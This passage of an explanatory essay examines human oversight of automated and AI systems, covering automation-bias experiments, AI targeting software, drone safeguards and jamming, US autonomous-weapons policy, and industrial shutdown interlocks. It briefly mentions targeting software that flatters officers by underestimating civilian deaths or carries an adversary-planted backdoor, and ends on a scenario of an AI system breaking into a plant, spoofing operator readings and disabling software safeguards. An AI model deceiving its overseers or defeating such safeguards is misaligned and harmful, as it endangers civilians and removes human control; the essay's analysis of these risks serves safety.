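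To find out why people make errors of commission, Skitka gave other students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how often each was right. The students mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people usually make these errors because they don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they dismiss it.

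In two of the scenarios, one about a car and one about a nuclear reactor, students tended to favour whichever source called for action. Shutting down a reactor is normally the cautious choice, so this tendency does little harm there. It would be much more dangerous in someone deciding whether to launch missiles, though questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how anyone would behave in that position.

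### Why people check a reliable machine less

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People have a reason to check a reliable machine less, because checking takes effort and almost always confirms what the machine reported. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving system and wrote that he got so comfortable with it that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

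Suppose that software gets one recommendation in 100 wrong, and that the officer who reviews its recommendations catches nine errors in ten. Ten wrong recommendations in every 10,000 get through. Engineers then cut the software's error rate to one in 1,000, but the officer relaxes in response and catches only one error in ten. Nine wrong recommendations in every 10,000 still get through, when only one would have if she had stayed as careful. The officer and the software are not independent safeguards, because how carefully she checks depends on how reliable the software has been.

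The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes decision software as brittle because its designers cannot anticipate every condition it will meet. Organisations keep a person in the loop largely to handle those unforeseen situations, but the person gets little practice at recognising them if the software handles everything else.

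### Identifying aircraft

Military researchers long had to rely on civilian studies such as these, so Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They did five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten real ones. In most rounds they received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

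People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate was about 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI trust it too much, while those with more know when to question it.

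Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, however, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers to an adviser's. The study is better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how often they are wrong to do so.

In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or under and had attended university.

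| | Young civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds with advice in which they changed their answer | 23% | 14% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which they switched to a wrong answer | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last two rows differ because the AI's advice was right in about half of the rounds, when nobody could follow wrong advice. Even the last row understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it includes people whose first answer was already wrong. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice misled roughly 35 per cent of the civilians and 11 per cent of the cadets who had started with the right answer.

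The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training. Among the young civilians, the description made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject correct advice from a machine, in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups. That figure is probably far too high. The calculation seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, because the number of rounds it uses matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as rejecting the AI's advice.

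The lower error rate among cadets is better supported, but it doesn't show that military training caused it. The civilians took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers, and they were better at the task from the start. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, and the difference remained. But neither predicted who followed wrong advice, so it isn't clear why the cadets made fewer errors. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission.

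### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested something closer to a decision to kill than identifying a picture of an aircraft. Schneier (2026) reprints its summary in *AI for Military Support*. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system and decided whether to approve strikes. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that they were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detail about the evidence. The study found no sign of automation bias.

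This is the best evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a targeting computer. But the study compared an AI adviser with a human one. An officer who approves 80 per cent of the AI's targets and 90 per cent of a colleague's is more sceptical of the AI, but might not be examining either set properly. The added detail made people more willing to accept the AI's targets, which is an improvement only if the targets were sound. The participants also knew that no one would die. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that the study cites reports of Israeli operators approving real targets in as little as 20 seconds.

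An Australian experiment found that soldiers may ignore a decision-support system. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops. The trainees had to shoot if the person showed hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions, perhaps because the trainees had been warned about errors and could see the person. The sample was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

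The trainees ignored the labels but did not always judge well themselves. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. When the person carried a camera, the wrong decision was to shoot, and correct labels did not prevent it.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Two well-known military disasters involved opposite mistakes. In the first, on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system had mistaken the returning aircraft for a missile that homes in on radars, and its operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and that poor communications had left them without a wider picture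 of the airspace. Ten days later another Patriot error killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. They say an established habit of relying on the automatic settings contributed.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off nearby. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, and the aircraft's transponder was sending a civilian code. But crew members mistook it for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The *Vincennes* shot it down about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board.

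Aegis displayed data that should have led the crew of the *Vincennes* to the right conclusion about the airliner, but the crew had to draw that conclusion themselves. One operator had also picked up a military code that probably came from another aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore simplify a little when they write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The captain of a nearby American frigate judged that the airliner was not a threat. Stress and the expectation of an attack seem to have mattered more on the *Vincennes* than any general dislike of computers.

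The Patriot operators needed better information from outside their system, whereas the *Vincennes* crew needed to pay closer attention to what their own system showed. A rule to distrust machines might therefore have kept the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but it would not have stopped the *Vincennes* from shooting down the airliner.

### Why the findings differ

People are most prone to automation bias when they have to search for contrary evidence. Skitka's students were busy using a joystick, and they had little reason to check the gauges because the aid had been right for so long. In her written scenarios, which presented both sources side by side, the bias disappeared. The Australian trainees were already looking at the person they had to judge, so the labels added little to what they could see.

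The kind of decision also matters. The Israeli participants had to approve a killing and lost nothing by refusing. The Patriot operators thought a missile might be about to hit them, so refusing seemed dangerous. Distrust of a machine protects people when it recommends an attack, but endangers them when it correctly shows that there is no threat. The Israeli study tested only the first situation, and the *Vincennes* is an example of the second.

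Training has helped in some cases, but rarely by just telling people to be careful. Skitka's students improved slightly when they learned what automation errors look like, but not when they were ordered to verify. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding airline pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, although pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check. A Patriot crew that practised on false alarms as well as real attacks might have done better, but nobody has tested that directly.

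An AI system's explanations can help a reviewer who has time to read them. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made people more willing to use the AI, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. An explanation also comes from the system under review, so it is not independent evidence. If the system has mistaken a school for a barracks, a fluent account of why it looks like a barracks could make the reviewer more likely to accept the mistake.

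### Do human checks mostly work?

The case for human checks is stronger than many critics of military AI allow. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, even with only seconds to look. The Israeli personnel were most sceptical of the AI when the most lives were at stake, which is when scepticism is most valuable. Human doubt also kept the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980 from escalating, as did Stanislav Petrov's doubt in 1983. Even an imperfect check is worthwhile, because a reviewer who rejects half of all wrong recommendations halves the number that lead to harm.

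Critics reply that armed forces buy this software for speed, which leaves people too little time to check its recommendations. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from a Canadian think tank, argues that human judgement becomes merely procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, claims that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day, and that officers rubber-stamped Israel's AI-generated targets in Gaza within seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human judgement was made before the software proposed any particular target.

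The claim about 1,000 strikes is too strong, because 125 people could review that many targets in an eight-hour day if each target took an hour. But armies adopt these systems partly to avoid employing so many people. With the Maven Smart System, a US Army corps used 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. An army could use some of the staff it saved to check targets more carefully, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the system for.

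Even careful checks on each strike don't limit the total number of people killed. Shereshevsky raises this as a theoretical concern, contrasting a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day. If an army struck all 50 each day, and each strike killed one civilian on average, about 3,000 civilians would die in two months. That would be mass harm even if every approval were lawful and carefully considered. Shereshevsky suggests stricter limits on civilian deaths in AI-assisted strikes, which would work more like an interlock than another human approval would.

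If a human check were the only remaining barrier to mass harm, it would have to be extremely reliable, and the experiments do not come close to showing that human checks are. A reviewer who followed 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations, as the cadets did, would have an even chance of letting through at least one of eight wrong recommendations, if each decision were independent. Such a check would be useful against ordinary mistakes but inadequate as the only barrier to mass harm.

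### A few minutes to judge a nuclear warning

None of these experiments resembles a president deciding whether to retaliate. Most participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and none of their decisions had real victims. A president would have advisers and would know that a mistake could kill millions. The experiments on strike approval suggest that such stakes would make a leader more cautious about a machine's advice. The *Vincennes* incident suggests that danger and a deadline can also make people see the threat they expect.

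The simulator studies are probably a better guide to how missile-warning officers behave, because these officers also spend long periods monitoring equipment that is usually right. Frequent conference calls about possible threats once helped protect them against automation bias by giving them constant practice at dismissing false ones. Software that filtered out most of these possible threats would save work but also remove much of that practice.

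Exercises could replace some of that experience, although people usually know when they are in one. Airports solve this problem by hiding fake weapons among real bags. Doing the same with a live missile-warning display would be reckless, since a simulated attack on live screens caused the 1979 alarm. Nuclear forces therefore can't easily measure how well their human check works under realistic conditions.

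Advisers add little protection if they all look at the same screen. Skitka's scenarios suggest that it would be more promising to show people the contrary evidence instead of expecting them to look for it. For example, if satellites reported a launch but radars detected no missiles, the display could show the radar result as prominently as the satellite warning, along with how often each system had been wrong. It would also have to show whether the missiles could have come within radar range yet.

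## Drones and other autonomous weapons

Missile-warning officers can compare reports from satellites and radars, but the pilot of a small attack drone usually has only the video from its camera, which may cut out seconds before impact. Most armed drones still depend on such a pilot. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. With many drones now, a person picks the target and software flies the last part of the attack.

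An armed drone may have up to four safeguards, each of which protects different people: a fuze that stays unarmed until after launch, limits on where and for how long the drone may attack, a communications link for calling off the attack, and a person who approves it.

### Fuzes

A fuze sets off a weapon's explosive at the target and keeps it from going off earlier. US military fuzes must meet the design standard MIL-STD-1316, which requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own. At least two of these features must unlock in response to different physical conditions of a real launch. An artillery shell, for example, accelerates violently in the barrel and spins thousands of times a minute. A shell that falls off a truck may get a sharp jolt, but it doesn't spin that fast.

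Slides from a conference of NDIA, a US defence industry association, specify that velocity and acceleration do not count as different conditions. They also recommend separate sensors for the fuze and the guidance system, so that a guidance fault is less likely to also arm the weapon.

The rule of two conditions dates from the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly had one safety mechanism and were prone to going off by accident, according to Redington (2024), in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a presentation by a US Army fuze engineer. Redington gives the highest probabilities of failure that the standard accepts:

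| Stage | Fuze arms too early | Fuze sets off the weapon too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After launch, before leaving the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After leaving the tube, before reaching a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limits on the fuze apply only until the weapon is far enough away not to hurt the people who launched it. After that, the fuze is supposed to arm, so it does not protect people at the target, even if the weapon is heading for the wrong one.

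Redington explains that Army reviewers treat the probability of a software failure as close to 100 per cent, so other parts of the fuze have to make it safe. Two independent hardware safety features that each fail once in 1,000 uses would keep the chance of an early detonation to one in a million, even if an AI system controlled the trigger and always made the wrong decision.

Small drones make this harder because a quadcopter takes off gently and does not spin, so its launch produces sensor readings much like those from being carried. Soldiers in Ukraine have also fitted grenades and anti-tank warheads to commercial drones with improvised fuzes that met no such standard. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an earlier edition of the standard, excludes hand grenades and explosives placed by hand, as well as nuclear weapons, which have separate rules.

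### Limits on area and time, abort links and approval

An area limit allows a weapon to attack only inside a set boundary, and a time limit makes it stop after a set period. These limits protect civilians and friendly troops who are outside the boundary or who arrive after the period ends. They don't protect people inside the boundary during that period, so their value depends on who is there. A square kilometre of open country at the front may contain a few soldiers, but the same area in a dense city can contain 20,000 people.

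A weapon also needs a way to determine its position. Most drones rely on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or replace with false signals. Ukraine has diverted many Russian attack drones this way, and some have flown into Belarus.

An abort link lets an operator cancel an attack after launch, which mainly protects people who come into view after the operator has approved the attack. Cancelling requires a working link, somebody watching, and enough time to react. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 100 metres in under four seconds.

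Operator approval protects people at the target only if the operator can identify them and actually considers the decision. In the experiments on targeting advice, soldiers varied widely in how well they did this.

### What jamming does to an abort link

A jammer drowns out a drone's radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with at least the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, the jammer's signal reaches the drone at least 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. The link is therefore most likely to fail close to the target, where the pilot can see the target best and has the most reason to abort.

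Designers have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. The cautious choice is to break off the attack, but then anyone with a jammer can stop it. The alternative is to let the drone finish the attack alone, with nobody able to call it off. This is the always/never conflict again, and an army at war usually gives more weight to "always".

In early 2025, analysts at RUSI estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming among the main causes. Ukrainian companies responded with cheap computer-vision modules. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps following it if the link drops. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that these modules could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It would be hard to persuade either army to give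 up that gain to keep an abort link.

Armies can counter jamming without making drones autonomous. From 2024, Russia and then Ukraine used many drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot can still see the drone's video and turn it away from a target. The fibre can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range.

Letting a drone finish an attack is a smaller step than letting it choose the target. A pilot who loses the link 500 metres out has already chosen the target, and the software only has to track it for about 18 seconds. If jamming covers the whole approach, the pilot never sees a target to mark, and the drone is useless unless it can find one itself. Stronger jamming therefore increases demand for fully autonomous weapons, although there is much less public evidence of their use in Ukraine than of software that finishes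 a pilot's attack.

A lost link also endangers the drone's owner. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own large S-70 drones over eastern Ukraine, apparently because operators had lost control of the drone.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Before that revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The 2023 version still does neither. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets up a review to check that they do.

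Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it against different targets or in a different environment.

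The directive requires realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, including a search for unexpected behaviour. Before the military fields a weapon, reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, that operators can understand its controls and switch its functions off, and that lawyers have reviewed it. When its software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

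The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed weapon can't receive that input, so it must end the attack. But the directive does not require a weapon to stop if it loses its link while still within its limits.

The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous unmanned systems, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from choosing their own targets if they lost contact. The 2023 version has no separate rule for this and relies on the definition of "semi-autonomous" to impose the same limit. It also states that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking, so it openly accepts some risk to keep the weapon effective.

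Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or drones against attacking equipment such as missiles;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming it.

The exemption for defence is practical, because incoming missiles may leave no time for a person to choose each target. But it seems to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for any weapon in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* concerns notifying lawmakers of such waivers.

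The drones used in Ukraine illustrate the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. If a pilot marks one particular tank and software completes the attack, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the pilot instructs it to find and attack any tank of that model in a valley, it is autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group" under the directive. The two drones could have the same airframe, camera and warhead. A drone that can work both ways needs the review, so software updates are the most important thing for reviewers to notice.

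### Has the directive changed?

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). No revised text appears to have been published by early December. An unpublished revision could exist, although the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the Pentagon must notify Congress of changes.

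Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and warned that an adversary might trigger accidents by manipulating systems that the military had rushed into service. A fuze cannot reduce this risk to the user's own side, because the weapon would already have travelled a safe distance and armed.

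The draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require a way for people to intervene or take manual control, records of how a system selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon office that would check the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

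A written rule also has to reach the people who build the weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials on four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The survey does not show that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and the principles are separate guidance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI, and a September memo shortened safety and legal reviews for counter-drone weapons.

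### Software that nominates targets

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". A decision-support system that analyses intelligence and recommends targets cannot release a weapon, so the directive does not cover it.

Brianna Rosen and Bill Anderson-Samways give an example in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask decision-support software for targets, and it combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list. Each entry has a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and requests options for a strike. When the target seems about to move, the software recalculates the options using only aircraft already nearby, whose available bomb has a larger blast. The officers and a military lawyer then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the risk that the target will escape.

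Software can find a target, rank it and estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. If people then approve the target, an ordinary guided bomb flies to its coordinates. The bomb is at most semi-autonomous, because people selected the target, and the software is not a weapon, so neither needs the senior review for autonomous weapons.

The directive draws the line here because it aims to prevent weapons from attacking things that nobody meant to attack, and in this example several people deliberately chose the target. The law of war still applies to their decision. But the arrangement depends more heavily on the human check than the directive acknowledges, since officers in a hurry may have no source other than the software for the facts they are supposed to judge. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that such software might give officers the answers they want, for instance by underestimating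 civilian deaths, or might contain a hidden flaw, planted by an adversary, that appears only in particular conditions. Researchers have seen these faults in experiments with advanced models, though not in a documented strike.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to this software. They want a named person to be accountable for each attack, careful human review of every AI-generated target, and records that investigators can check. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. A bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would apply the review to "supporting" AI as well as to weapons, and require a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended or illegal ways.

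A definition that is too broad could overwhelm the reviewers with translation tools and maps. A rule limited to software that proposes people or places to attack would exclude most of these tools and still close the most dangerous part of the gap.

The gap may soon matter more. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor. It also includes a warning against relying too heavily on AI. A Pentagon official responded by describing current practice rather than this future move, saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

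### Limits set by AI companies

An AI company can add its own safeguard by barring customers from using its models for certain purposes. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was using on classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

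Anthropic argued that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A developer has good reason to know how its models fail. A model that writes good software may still be bad at recognising a surrendering soldier. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, agreed with the company on this point.

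The government argues that elected leaders and the military chain of command should decide how to fight, within the law, and that soldiers must be able to count on their equipment. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year.

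The government's argument is strong against a remote off switch, because an army could not rely on air defences that a supplier might disable during a battle, and an intruder might find the switch. The argument is weaker against a restriction that both sides agree on before the contract starts, because the army then knows what it is buying and can get another product for the forbidden task. According to public accounts, Anthropic's limits were agreed on in this way.

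Such limits are a weak barrier to mass harm, though, whichever side is right. A contract clause does not physically stop anything, and a company may not know how a customer uses its model on a secret network. The customer can also switch to a supplier with looser terms. The vision software that guides a cheap drone works without a leading laboratory's language model.

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 to keep its products out of the fighting. Both armies kept using its drones in large numbers because they could buy them through other countries.

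### The UN conference of November 2026

A treaty could set limits that do not depend on a single company or defence department. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

Their five-day review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews reported that the countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The countries did not decide whether it would be binding. The experts will recommend whether it should be, and one possibility is a binding protocol to the convention.

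The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

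No treaty specifically limits these weapons, and none is likely to before late 2028. But the Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission includes quickly building large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons.

### Thousands of drones against one warhead

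One nuclear warhead can kill tens of thousands of people, so its designers accept only a one-in-a-million chance that an accident will set it off. A small drone usually kills one person or a few, so much weaker safeguards may be reasonable unless many drones could fail together.

Suppose that a false signal makes 10,000 drones start to attack civilians, and that each drone's safeguards have a 99 per cent chance of stopping it. If the safeguards fail independently, about 100 drones will attack, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. That would be terrible, but probably not mass harm. If instead all the drones run the same software, so that their safeguards either all work or all fail, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 attack, and otherwise none do. The average number of attacks is still 100, but thousands of people could die at once.

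For the fleet to be as safe against this as a warhead is against an accident, the chance of a shared fault would have to be about one in a million. Nobody knows how to demonstrate that for complex software, and the Army's fuze reviewers do not try to. Hardware in each fuze would help while the drones were in storage, but not once they were in the air.

The same calculation doesn't apply if the owner wants the drones to kill people, because then no safeguard has to fail. Drones have probably already killed tens of thousands of soldiers in Ukraine, and UN monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones there between February 2022 and April 2025. The total is well above the threshold for mass harm, although it accumulated over years, through a huge number of separate human decisions.

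Those separate decisions are a kind of safeguard, because a massacre by 1,000 piloted drones needs many willing pilots, and some might refuse or reveal the plan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomy would remove this obstacle, since a few people could then launch as many weapons as they could afford. His argument does not depend on any advance in AI, because software that finds people in video is already cheap.

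The military analyst Paul Scharre replied in 2017 that such a massacre would require governments to mass-produce tiny killer drones and then fail to guard them, and that even wire mesh could stop the drones. Ukraine has since made more than two million drones in a year. Ukrainian and Russian forces now hang nets over roads near the front, and these stop some drones, which supports Scharre's point about mesh.

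Private groups have used drones on a far smaller scale. The Islamic State dropped small explosives from commercial quadcopters in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it had stopped them all. Even Ukraine's intelligence service needed more than 18 months to prepare its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases. It hid 117 drones in trucks and used a separate pilot for each one.

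Display companies already fly more than 10,000 drones from one computer, so coordinating the flight of thousands is no longer the difficult part. But those drones carry no explosives and follow planned routes over a prepared site, without jamming. Attackers would need thousands of working warheads, which they couldn't buy in a shop. Small drones fly only a short distance on a battery, so somebody would have to bring them close to the target and prepare them without attracting attention. People under attack would also go indoors. An AI system could help with the planning and the software, but people or machines would still have to handle the explosives and transport.

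Interlocks in the drones provide very little of this protection. A home-built drone has only the safeguards its builder chooses to include. Commercial drones used to have one useful area limit, DJI software that kept the company's aircraft out of airports and other sensitive places. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of these restrictions in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

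## Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, power grids and biology

Unlike the builder of a drone, the owner of a chemical plant usually can't leave out the safeguards. Regulators and insurers expect several barriers between a control-room mistake and a release of toxic gas, because such a release can kill as many people as a weapon can. The 1984 leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands.

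### How a plant shuts itself down

A large plant normally has two separate sets of controls. The ordinary control system continuously adjusts heat, flow and pressure to keep production going. The *safety instrumented system* only monitors the process until a measurement passes a fixed limit, then shuts it down. Like simpler industrial interlocks, it consists of sensors, controllers and devices that act on the process, usually valves, according to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. It shares none of these parts with the ordinary controls, so a faulty AI controller that overheats a vessel cannot stop the shutdown.

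A shutdown system may sit unused for years, and a part can break without anyone noticing, so technicians test it regularly. If a disabling fault develops once in 50 years on average, and technicians test the system every year, each fault lasts about six months before they find it. The system is therefore out of action about 1 per cent of the time and would fail in about 1 emergency in 100. Testing only every five years would raise that to about 1 in 20. International standards grade shutdown systems by the share of emergencies in which they would fail. That share must be below 1 in 10 for the lowest grade and below 1 in 10,000 for the highest.

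### Reactors and power lines

A nuclear reactor's protection system does the same job with more duplication. Many reactors have four separate channels of sensors that measure things such as power, pressure and the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shuts down if any two channels detect a dangerous reading. If each channel fails to detect 1 in 100 real emergencies, and the channels fail independently, the chance that at least three fail and block the shutdown is about 1 in 250,000.

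Letting any single channel shut down the reactor would be safer still, but it would cause many more needless shutdowns. If each channel had a 1 per cent chance of a false reading on a given day, the reactor would shut down needlessly about one day in 25. Requiring two channels to agree would reduce that to about one day in 1,700.

In many reactor designs, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Cutting the current drops the rods, which stop the chain reaction, so a power failure shuts the reactor down without software. But just after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of its full-power heat, and pumps or some other means must carry that heat away for days. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake. A tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, the cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

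Power grids use *protective relays*, which measure the current and voltage on a line or in a transformer. If they detect a short circuit, they open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, before the equipment burns. This protects the equipment but can cut off electricity that people depend on. In August 2003, relays across the north-eastern United States and Canada disconnected overloaded lines and generators, largely as designed. Each disconnection pushed more load onto the remaining lines, and about 50 million people lost power.

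A blackout rarely kills as many people as a toxic gas cloud. Texas attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power for days. A blackout would probably have to last weeks to cause mass harm, which would require damage to equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers. Relays normally prevent such damage, so they protect against mass harm even though they cannot guarantee that the power stays on.

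### One disaster in a million years

Like warhead designers, plant engineers multiply the failure rates of successive safeguards, a method they call *layer of protection analysis*. Suppose a dangerous upset occurs in a plant once in ten years. The operator misses it 1 time in 10, the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100, and so does the relief valve, a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The expected rate of disasters is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 per year, or one in a million years.

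Even if a clumsy AI controller made dangerous upsets ten times as common, at one a year, the plant would still have only one disaster every 100,000 years on average.

An attacker changes the calculation much more. Suppose a person or an AI system breaks into the plant's networks, deliberately causes the upset, shows the operator normal readings and disables everything that runs on software.

| | Random failure | Deliberate attack |
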